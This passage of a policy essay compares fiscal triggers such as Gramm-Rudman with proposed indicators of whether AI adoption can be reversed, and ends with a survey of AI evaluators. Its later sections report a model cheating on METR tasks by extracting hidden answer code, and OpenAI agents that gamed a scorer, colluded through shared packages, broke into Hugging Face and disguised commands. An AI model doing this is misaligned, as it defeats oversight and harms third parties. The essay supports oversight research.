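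In September 1987 Congress made the cuts automatic again by giving OMB, the office it had distrusted two years earlier, the power to trigger them. The CBO still published its own estimate, and OMB had to explain any differences. Congress also raised the 1988 deficit limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

The White House already had a reason to forecast optimistically, because the president's budget proposal had to meet the target. In February 1987 it projected a deficit of $108 billion under its 1988 budget. The CBO estimated $134.4 billion, mostly because it expected a weaker economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

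A year later the White House predicted growth of 2.9 percent in 1988 and 3.1 percent in 1989, while the CBO predicted 1.8 and 2.6 percent. Many members of Congress were happy to use the higher forecast because they didn't want a fight over cuts just before a presidential election. The Los Angeles Times' *But if Reagan's Wrong on the Economy, Congress Is in Trouble* quoted Representative Charles Schumer as saying that if the economy went only a little soft, "OMB will bail us out". In October 1988, OMB (1988) put the 1989 deficit just below the $146 billion that would have triggered cuts, but the actual deficit was $152 billion.

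That episode does not prove that OMB shaded its forecast. Later data show that the economy grew faster in 1988 than either office had predicted, so the White House's growth forecast was the more accurate one. A 1990 study by Robert Reischauer, then director of the CBO, provides better evidence of bias. The study, cited in Auerbach's *The U.S. Fiscal Problem* (1994), found that the gap between OMB's budget projections and the CBO's re-estimates of the same budgets widened after the law took effect. Reischauer was comparing his own office with its rival, but the timing is consistent with the incentive the law created.

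Politicians could also meet a target without changing the forecast, by moving costs to another year. The law relied on a single estimate of the economy, made in August, and revisions after the October deadline did not count. A government could sell an asset and count the proceeds at once, although it would lose the asset's income in later years. Reischauer estimated that half of the deficit reduction under the law came from one-time savings such as asset sales.

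Auerbach found the same pattern in the CBO's records. Before 1985, the average policy change raised the current year's deficit and lowered later ones. Under the new law, policy changes reduced the current year's deficit considerably but did little to reduce the deficit five years ahead.

Even a respectable reform could help Congress avoid automatic spending cuts. The 1986 tax reform raised revenue at once by abolishing a tax credit for business investment. It partly compensated companies with lower tax rates, which reduced revenue over many years. That August, OMB and the CBO estimated that the 1987 deficit would require automatic cuts of $19.4 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *1987 Tax Windfall Could Help Meet Gramm-Rudman Target* reported that Congress could use the tax bill to avoid these cuts, and they never took effect.

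### Why Congress abandoned the targets

The table's deficit figures come from Irving (1996), *Budget Process*, which is testimony by an official of Congress's audit office. Its history of the cuts comes from Keith (2004), *Budget Sequesters*.

| Fiscal year | Target, 1985 law ($ billion) | Target, 1987 law ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) | Automatic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221 | $11.7 billion, carried out in full |
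| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 | None required |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 | $20.0 billion, replaced by a budget deal after two months |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 152 | None required |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 | $16.1 billion, reduced by a later law to $4.55 billion |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 | Congress replaced the targets |
| 1992 | – | 28 | 290 | – |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255 | – |

By autumn 1990 even OMB expected a 1991 deficit of $147.3 billion, more than twice the target. The law would have cut defence programmes by 34.7 percent and other non-exempt programmes by 31.6 percent. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a $500 billion package over five years and replaced the fixed targets with different limits. Irving told Congress that "no process can force agreement where one does not exist". Auerbach (2008) concludes in *Federal Budget Rules* that US budget rules stop working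 once they demand much more than politicians are willing to do.

Gramm could fairly answer that the threat had worked in 1990, because it pushed both parties into a deal. Mitchell (1990) also defended the law in the Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, noting that federal spending had grown by only 1.4 percent a year after inflation since 1985, compared with 4 percent in the previous five years. Other things had changed too, so the slowdown cannot all be due to the law. Auerbach found signs that the successive US budget rules affected spending, but he called any conclusion about deficits highly tentative.

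Irving also criticised the law for holding Congress responsible for the deficit regardless of its cause. A recession could trigger the same cuts as higher spending unless Congress suspended the process. A programme that had already been cut would lose the same percentage as one that had grown. The 1990 law instead capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required new tax and benefit laws, taken together, not to increase the deficit. The capped spending fell from 9.2 percent of GDP in 1990 to 7.2 percent in 1996, although the end of the Cold War made that much easier.

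A trigger for the benefits agency would have to deal with the same distinction. The agency might need longer to take its work back from the AI system because managers closed the training course, or because other employers hired away its caseworkers. Fining the managers would be unfair in the second case. But claimants need trained caseworkers in both cases, so it makes sense for a trigger to reopen the course without anyone having to establish who was at fault.

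### The EU puts its procedure on hold

The EU's deficit procedure gave the final decision to politicians from the start. The European Commission monitored deficits and recommended action, and national finance ministers, meeting as the Council, voted on its recommendations. The Commission opened the procedure for Germany with a report in November 2002 and for France with a report in April 2003, according to the legal study *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*.

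Germany and France were still over the 3 percent deficit limit in autumn 2003. The Commission wanted ministers to threaten them with penalties unless they cut their deficits by at least 0.8 percent of GDP in 2004 and got below 3 percent in 2005. On 25 November 2003 the proposal failed to win a majority, as Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France* explains. The ministers instead put the procedure on hold and welcomed the two governments' promises to meet the limit in 2005.

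The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the procedure and rewrite earlier recommendations. But it dismissed as inadmissible the complaint that they had failed to adopt the Commission's proposal. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, noted that this appeared to leave ministers free to ignore the Commission.

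A better monitor would not have changed the result. France and Germany did not dispute that their deficits were above 3 percent, since they had promised to bring them below it. The ministers voting were colleagues of the two concerned, and any of them might need leniency in a later year. In 2011 the EU changed the voting rule for penalties on euro-area countries, so that a penalty the Commission recommends takes effect unless a large majority of ministers rejects it.

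### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is broader and says that a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target. The measure was informative partly because nobody had a reason to manipulate it, and people have a reason once it becomes a target.

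Economists usually dismissed OMB's midyear forecast as too optimistic, and it had little influence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Expect Too-Rosy White House Growth Forecast*. It attracted much more attention once it helped determine the size of automatic spending cuts. In *Gramm-Rudman-Hollings' Hold on Budget Policy* (1989), Miller, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, credited the deficit targets with restraining spending but expected the government to work harder to escape them. The euro-area governments that almost never forecast a deficit above 3 percent were responding to a similar incentive.

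Suppose the benefits agency must reopen its training course if fewer than 60 of its staff have decided a claim in the past year. It could give one easy claim to each of 60 managers every December. The count would stay at 60 while the agency lost the ability to handle difficult claims. The monitor could make this harder by choosing the claims itself and testing staff without notice, although the agency would then have a reason to dispute the choice of claims.

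A trigger also gives people more reason to attack the monitor. Under the 1989 target of $136 billion, an estimated deficit of $145.9 billion required no cuts, but an estimate of $146.1 billion required $10.1 billion in cuts, enough to bring the deficit down to the target. Lowering the estimate by about 0.1 percent could therefore avoid $10.1 billion in cuts, and outsiders would struggle to detect such a small change. A government that cannot influence the estimate has more reason to replace the person who makes it. It can also switch off the rule, as Colombia did in 2025.

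If the response grows gradually with the estimate, an agency gains less from a small reduction. If the benefits agency had to fund five training places for every month above the threshold, lowering the estimate by a week would save it roughly one place. The agency would still want a lower estimate, but no single small change would be worth disputing with the monitor.

### False alarms and the cost of a second reading

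Even an honest monitor will sometimes set off a trigger by mistake. Suppose higher values of an indicator are worse, the threshold is 3.0, and each reading has a standard error of 0.5. If the true value is 2.5, a reading crosses the threshold when chance pushes it up by more than one standard error. If errors are normally distributed, that happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that two independent readings in a row cross the threshold is 0.159 × 0.159, or 2.5 percent.

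Requiring a second reading also makes it easier to miss a real problem. At a true value of 3.5, one reading crosses the threshold 84 percent of the time, but two in a row do so only 71 percent of the time. Averaging the two readings detects more problems than requiring both to cross, because a very high reading can make up for one just below the threshold, but it also gives more false alarms.

| Rule for acting | False alarms at a true value of 2.5 | Detection at a true value of 3.5 |
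|---|---|---|
| One reading above 3.0 | 16% | 84% |
| Two readings in a row above 3.0 | 2.5% | 71% |
| Average of two readings above 3.0 | 8% | 92% |

False alarms accumulate when a monitor publishes every year. If the true value stayed at 2.5 for ten years, a rule triggered by one reading would have an 82 percent chance of giving at least one false alarm. Requiring two such readings in a row would lower that chance to 18 percent. A monitor that repeatedly forces an agency to act for no reason will lose support, which is a strong argument for waiting for a second reading.

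However, waiting for a second reading delays the response. At a true value of 3.5, the one-reading rule sets off a response after an average of 1.2 readings, while a rule that requires two in a row takes 2.6. With annual readings, the difference is about 17 months. The benefits agency, which went from 100 experienced caseworkers to 30 in five years, would lose about 20 more in that time.

Requiring two readings reduces false alarms by 13 percentage points in this example and increases missed problems by the same amount. If the two true values are equally likely, a second reading is worth requiring only when a false alarm does more harm than a missed problem, and the difference must also be large enough to justify the delay. Pausing staff cuts for a year costs little, so one reading should be enough. Switching off the AI system and hiring 300 people would be expensive if the alarm were false,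 so a second reading makes more sense there.

The monitor could shorten the delay by sending a second team to repeat the measurement within weeks whenever a reading crosses the line. This helps only if the second team collects its own evidence. If both readings rely on the same managers' answers, they will contain the same errors, and in the worst case the false-alarm rate will stay at 16 percent.

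Deliberate bias makes a two-reading rule much weaker. If the agency can lower every reading by 0.5, a single reading will detect a true value of 3.5 only half the time, and two consecutive readings will both detect it only a quarter of the time. A legislature that expects manipulation should therefore be more cautious about requiring repeated confirmation.

### Automatic action, comply or explain, or a compulsory vote

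Automatic action is most useful when delay is harmful and the response is modest and easy to undo. It can also help people act on a goal they already share. Auerbach argues that when legislators each want a low deficit but also more money for their own priorities, an overall limit can restrain them all at once. Government departments may likewise agree that some staff should be able to work without AI, while each hopes that another department will pay for them. The threatened action must be one that politicians would allow, unlike the threat to cut defence spending by a third.

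A comply-or-explain duty suits a new indicator whose errors nobody yet understands. A false alarm requires only a written explanation, so the agency has less reason to attack the monitor. The monitor can also learn from the replies, since an agency may know of a real flaw in the method. EU governments must already reply to their fiscal councils in this way, but the replies can be empty. After 1987, OMB had to explain how its figures differed from the CBO's, but it still used its own economic forecasts.

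The advantage of a compulsory vote on an expensive or disputed response is that elected politicians make the decision. A deadline and a ban on amendments prevent them from ignoring the monitor's report or replacing the proposal with something vaguer. In the United States, a vote also avoids the problem in *Bowsher*, because Congress itself passes the law that requires the action. The EU's experience in 2003 shows the weakness of a vote where nothing happens without agreement. If the response goes ahead unless a majority votes against it, politicians who want to avoid it have to say so publicly.

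One indicator can trigger all three responses. A first reading above 12 months could automatically stop the benefits agency from cutting more caseworkers, since the agency can easily resume the cuts if the reading was wrong. The agency would also have to accept the estimate or publicly explain what was wrong with it. If a second team confirmed the problem, parliament would have to vote within a fixed time on whether to pay for new caseworkers.

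## What would indicators of AI reversibility measure?

A trigger set at 12 months requires an estimate of how long an organisation would take to return to working without AI, and researchers have not agreed on how to produce one. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, write that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the loss of human decision-making. Several proposals appeared in 2025 and 2026, but most describe what to measure without providing measurements, and few concern reversal.

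Many of the indicators respond to the "gradual disempowerment" argument made by Kulveit and co-authors in 2025, which holds that people can lose influence over companies and governments without any AI system rebelling. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. If AI systems do this work better or more cheaply, each organisation has good reason to use them, and competition pushes the hesitant to follow. Organisations then need people less, so people lose bargaining power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, summarises the central step: people who matter less to these organisations become less able to keep them in line with human values.

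*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of a permanent loss of human influence assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, the loss might stop well before it became permanent. An indicator can be useful to both sides because it measures the current situation without predicting how far AI will advance.

Indicators of AI reversibility would need to measure whether people could regain influence they have lost to AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A count of decisions made by AI covers only the loss. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts single actions by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, into five classes of reversibility, but being able to undo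 individual decisions isn't enough either. A benefits agency might be able to overturn every decision its AI system makes and still be unable to decide next month's claims without it.

### Work handed to AI

The amount of work AI does is the easiest thing to count. Boudreaux suggests in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. Shu and Wei propose measuring the share of decisions that originate with machines in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026). *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, would have each team keep a register of the work it has delegated, with the reason and the results. A monitor could add up these registers across a government.

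A high total need not be a bad sign. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who use AI to write all their code may not have lost any power that matters. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human–AI Systems* (Di Santi, 2026) proposes several metrics, including a "dependency ratio", to distinguish AI that preserves expertise from AI that gradually replaces it.

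Override rates are ambiguous too. Suppose the agency's staff overrule the system on 8 percent of claims in its first year and 2 percent in its third. The system may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. The LessWrong post suggests testing reviewers with examples they should reject. If they catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the override rate probably fell because the system improved. If they catch only 10, they are approving most of the errors put in front of them. A commenter on the post added that staff may notice an error and still let it through for fear of liability.

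Moon and Boudreaux look instead at who has the power to decide. They call a group a decisive coalition if its members can settle a question by agreeing, and a minimal one if it would lose that power if any one member left. A panel of five that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If they take a third, people can no longer decide anything without an AI system's vote. Counting seats would not reveal an AI system's influence if it drew up the shortlist from which five people chose. Moon and Boudreaux list such control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose influence.

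### Human capacity to take it back

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a written manual procedure counts as a fallback only if people are available to do the work, still know how to do it without AI, and practise often enough to stay competent. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) would have organisations report their operators' capacity at the system's first certification and over time afterwards.

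Some skills fade quickly. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of experienced endoscopists who had used AI for 12 weeks. When they worked without it again, they found precancerous growths at a 21 percent lower rate. In another study, 38 percent of airline pilots who had long relied on autopilot failed basic tests of awareness in a simulator.

Park and colleagues model this loss with two quantities between 0 and 1: human skill, H, and the share of work delegated to AI, D. Skill changes over time according to the equation

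dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens at a rate set by α and depends on both practice and existing skill. The second is forgetting, which happens at a rate set by β and speeds up as people delegate more. If an organisation takes all its work back, D is 0 and only learning remains. With half its skill left, it relearns about 25 times as fast as with none. In the model, recovery therefore gets slower the longer an organisation waits to take its work back.

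In simulations by Park and colleagues, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more skill than the baseline. These results depend on the model's equations. The researchers fitted the forgetting rate in each field to a single observation, which they acknowledge leaves no data to test the model. Their prediction that skill collapses suddenly once AI passes a certain level of capability also comes from simulation.

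Other estimates of the rate of loss differ widely. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8 percent of their capacity a year, yet supports this partly with a study that found skill losses of 10 to 15 percent a month. Even 10 percent a month compounds to a loss of 72 percent in a year. A monitor therefore has to test what staff can still do, because it can't calculate this from the date when they last did the work.

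### Concentration and barriers to exit

Even an organisation with capable staff may depend on computers and software that a few companies control. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index of how power is shifting among the companies, governments and other groups that shape AI. The index is only a concept, and they warn against reducing power to one number or to resources such as money.

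Competition authorities already use a simpler measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. If four companies each held 25 percent of the computing capacity available for AI, the index would be 2,500. If one held 70 percent and the other three held 10 percent each, it would be 5,200. The index does not measure whether a customer could move to another supplier.

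The authority given to AI systems is harder to measure than the number of computers. Shu and Wei would bar AI systems from taking decisions that are very costly to reverse, directly controlling critical resources such as weapons, or expanding their own permissions without outside approval. A monitor could count breaches of these limits, but someone would first have to define "very costly".

Contracts are easier to inspect. A monitor could record the notice period, any exit fee, and whether the customer can take its data away in a form that another supplier can use. Good terms may still be of little use, as with the benefits agency's right to cancel at 90 days' notice. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes lock-in in terms of how deeply an organisation has built a system into its work and how few credible alternatives it has. Its economic model predicts that as lock-in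 grows, paperwork can stay in good order while organisations do less to detect and prevent harm. Though still only a prediction, this gives a monitor reason to test exits as well as read contracts.

### The training pauses of 2026

A successful stop is better evidence of reversibility than a plan to stop, and AI developers paused some of their training in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

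These pauses show that large developers can interrupt valuable work under commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence that anyone else could force developers to stop, because the companies themselves chose what to pause and for how long, and reported the result. Pausing training also leaves existing systems in use, so no benefits agency had to manage without one. A monitor could make future pauses more informative by recording the hours between the decision and the stop, the share of computing that stopped, and who had the power to restart it.

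### A drill at the benefits agency

A drill at the benefits agency could produce a complete reversibility indicator. It would be the number of months from an order to stop using the AI system until the agency again decides as many claims, as accurately, as it did before the hand-over. The agency would also report the cost. In this example, its 400 caseworkers used to decide 20 claims each a month, or 8,000 in total, and reviewers found 95 percent of the decisions correct. The monitor must take this baseline from old records, or the agency could later claim that its standards had always been lower.

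For the drill, the monitor draws a random sample of closed claims that reviewers have already checked and removes the decisions. The agency's 30 remaining caseworkers then spend two weeks deciding the claims without the AI system. At the old pace and accuracy, they would decide 300 claims and get 285 right. Suppose they decide 210 and get 189 right. Their correct decisions are 66 percent of the old number, so the 30 people count as about 20 caseworkers working at the old pace and accuracy.

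The monitor also invites 40 of the 370 former caseworkers, chosen at random, to return for paid work. If six accept, about 55 of the 370 would probably come back in an emergency. The agency has to train any other caseworkers it needs. It needs a month to start the first class, each course lasts six months, and a new class of 25 can start every month.

| | Agency's own estimate | Monitor's estimate after the drill |
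|---|---|---|
| Current staff who can do the work | 75, including 45 who have only handled complaints | 20 |
| Former caseworkers who would return | 200 | 55 |
| New caseworkers needed | 125 | 325 |
| Classes of 25 | 5 | 13 |
| Time until the last class finishes | 11 months | 19 months |

With only 75 caseworkers for the first seven months, about 45,000 claims would be waiting when the first class finished training. If training cost $12,000 a person, the agency would pay $3.9 million once. Wages belong in a separate line because the agency would pay them every year.

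Most of the uncertainty comes from the invitations. Only 40 people were invited, so the true share willing to return could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29 percent, which gives a range of 17 to 21 months. Class size matters as much. If the agency could fill only 20 places in each class, it would need 23 months. An error of five in the number of full-strength caseworkers would add at most one class, or one month. The monitor should therefore spend most of its effort checking recruitment and training, even though the claims test looks more rigorous. That would change if the agency still had hundreds of caseworkers.

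An annual drill and quarterly reports of staff numbers would suit an agency that loses about 14 experienced caseworkers a year. A year between drills would be too long for work like endoscopy, where skill may fade within weeks.

The agency could game the drill by letting staff rehearse, or by paying former caseworkers to promise to return. It could also exclude the AI system from the drill but let caseworkers use another AI tool built into their search software. An unannounced date, a real offer of paid work and an inspection of the computers would make these tricks harder. Using closed claims protects the public from mistakes made during the drill, but it makes the work easier than usual because nobody has to call a claimant for missing information. The monitor could add a few live claims, with a second caseworker checking each decision.

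The indicator measures how hard it would be to go back, not whether going back would be worthwhile. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) shows how a count of failures alone can mislead. Suppose the AI system gets 8 percent of claims wrong, caseworkers get 5 percent wrong, and each mistake costs $4,000. Returning to caseworkers would save an average of $120 a claim in mistakes. If their decisions cost $200 more each, the agency would lose $80 a claim overall, even though counting only mistakes would make the return look worthwhile.

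### One model, three time horizons

Scoring rules can change a result more than any real change in what the test measures. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

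| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | – | Yes |

If a law required action above 24 hours, the choice of how to treat the cheating would alone decide whether the law applied. Even under METR's standard method, it would be unclear whether the model exceeded the threshold, because 24 hours lies well inside the estimate's interval. Excluding the cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which makes the estimate almost useless. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

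A time horizon measures what AI can do, not whether people could manage without it, but the drill needs a similar scoring rule. A caseworker might find notes that the AI system left in an old file and use them to decide the claim. Suppose the agency still had 300 caseworkers working at 66 percent of the old output, and a third of their correct decisions relied on such notes. Counting those decisions would give the equivalent of 198 caseworkers at full output, and rejecting them would give 132. The difference is nearly three training classes, or about three months. The monitor should choose its rule before the drill and publish the results under both rules.

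### How far the comparison with economic statistics holds

Statisticians in different countries calculate GDP by largely shared rules, but no such rules exist for measuring reversibility. An international handbook on building indices sets out ten steps, and Kim and colleagues concentrate on the first, developing a theory of what the index should measure. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, went further and tried out indicators of Australia's ability to withstand harm from AI. They struggled to find up-to-date data and, without an ideal level or comparable scores from other countries, to tell whether Australia's results were good enough.

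Much of the data would come from private companies, as it does for the US jobs report. The survey behind that report covers so many employers that one refusal makes little difference. But if three companies supplied most of a government's AI systems, one refusal could leave a third of the market out of the data.

Measures of AI also go out of date quickly. Park and colleagues compare AI scores with those of human experts and cap the ratio at 1. On the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 reached the cap in March 2023, so the measure could not show later progress. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the ratio rose from 0.78 to the cap in about two years. A drill should stay useful longer, because it tests people, and the agency's work changes more slowly than AI does. The monitor would still have to adjust the drill whenever benefit rules changed.

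The lack of a later outcome to check against is harder to fix. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can check its jobs estimate against unemployment insurance records, and anyone can compare a deficit forecast with the actual deficit. But if a monitor reports that an arrangement has become irreversible, people may never try to reverse it. If they try and fail, they may have given up too soon, so even repeated failures would not prove the monitor right, although one success would prove it wrong.

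Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking about events that anyone could verify. A Forecasting Research Institute study includes a question on whether AI will cause "administrative disempowerment" before 2030. One way to meet the definition is for AI systems to cut off at least 1 percent of a country's people from a significant part of their money for a year. Manifold and Metaculus both list the question as *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, and the estimate was 34 percent on Manifold and 7.9 percent, from 16 forecasters, on Metaculus. Events will show which estimate was closer, because the question does not ask whether the disempowerment is irreversible. The answer would still be yes if a government unfroze the accounts the following year.

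A monitor can test its estimates of how long reversal would take. If it estimates that an agency would need 19 months to return to working without AI, a long system failure or the end of a contract would show whether the first stages went as predicted. Enough such cases would give the monitor a record of how far off its estimates in months were, but they would not test a claim that the agency's use of AI is irreversible.

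National accounts also began without standards. Simon Kuznets gave the US Congress his estimates of national income in 1934, and the United Nations did not publish its first international system of accounts until 1953. Statisticians had to settle questions with no obviously correct answer, such as whether to count unpaid housework, and the figures became useful because everyone followed the same conventions. A monitor could likewise begin with rough estimates and improve its rules in public. But Kuznets could add up wages and profits in dollars, while an index of reversibility would have to combine months, skills and contract terms. This is a reason to publish a few separate indicators, such as the time needed to take a service back, before trying to produce a single score for a whole country.

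## Who measures AI today, and how independent are they?

Most organisations that measure AI study what models can do and whether they misbehave. None of the main ones regularly measures how long a benefits agency would take to get working again without its AI system. But the companies they measure own the best data, a problem that a reversibility monitor would also face. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI research, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

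How far a measurer can resist pressure from the people it measures depends on its legal basis, who grants it access, who funds it, who can dismiss its head, and whether it may publish without consent.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. This is somewhat relevant to reversibility, because researchers who no longer lead the work may lose the ability to take it over again.

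Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If a newer model gave higher ratings than an older one for the same work, the index would rise even if the research had not changed. Anthropic could test for this by having one model rate the work from both months and asking people to rate a sample again. The result also depends on whether the index counts tasks or hours. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 three-hour tasks, Claude's share would be 26 percent of the tasks but only about 10 percent of the hours.

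The company controls the data, the method and the decision to publish. Its risk report of August 2026 shows how this control lets it tell the public less without saying anything false. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company exceeded that. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

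### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied the same question from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

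Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmark scores on one scale. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

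Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may be right about their own tasks, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. METR (2026) had already warned against relying on such answers in May, when it criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

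Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still give its broadest conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but it means the public has to trust METR, whereas an economist could recalculate much of a fiscal council's work.

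METR used its limited freedom in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR relies on donations and takes no fees from AI developers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It accepts free use of their models. Taking no fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

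Epoch AI, another nonprofit research group, depends less on that goodwill because it works mostly from public information. But OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the test.

### Six days inside OpenAI

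METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best example of what outsiders can learn from a developer's internal records. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack but not why. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

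OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But about 1,200 communicated through a shared store of software packages, and some 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had received tasks that, by mistake, had no solution. They looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer and within hours had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers.

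The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, though an outsider would more likely have guessed that they wanted to steal them.

OpenAI chose the dates and questions that METR's review covered. The review left out earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for preventing another attack. The data missed a small fraction of the agents' activity, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable.

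OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private report. METR paraphrased some of the rest. It wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

The researchers also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They acknowledged that this concern affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A fiscal council with a legal mandate has less reason to worry about this, because a finance ministry cannot respond to a harsh report by refusing an assessment of the next budget.

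According to The Decoder, METR has since said that for a fuller investigation, researchers would need to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could learn still more by removing parts of the training data and observing whether the behaviour changed.

### The embedded-evaluator pledge

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

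On 15 October, Anthropic announced the terms of access for METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stayed off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what was removed.

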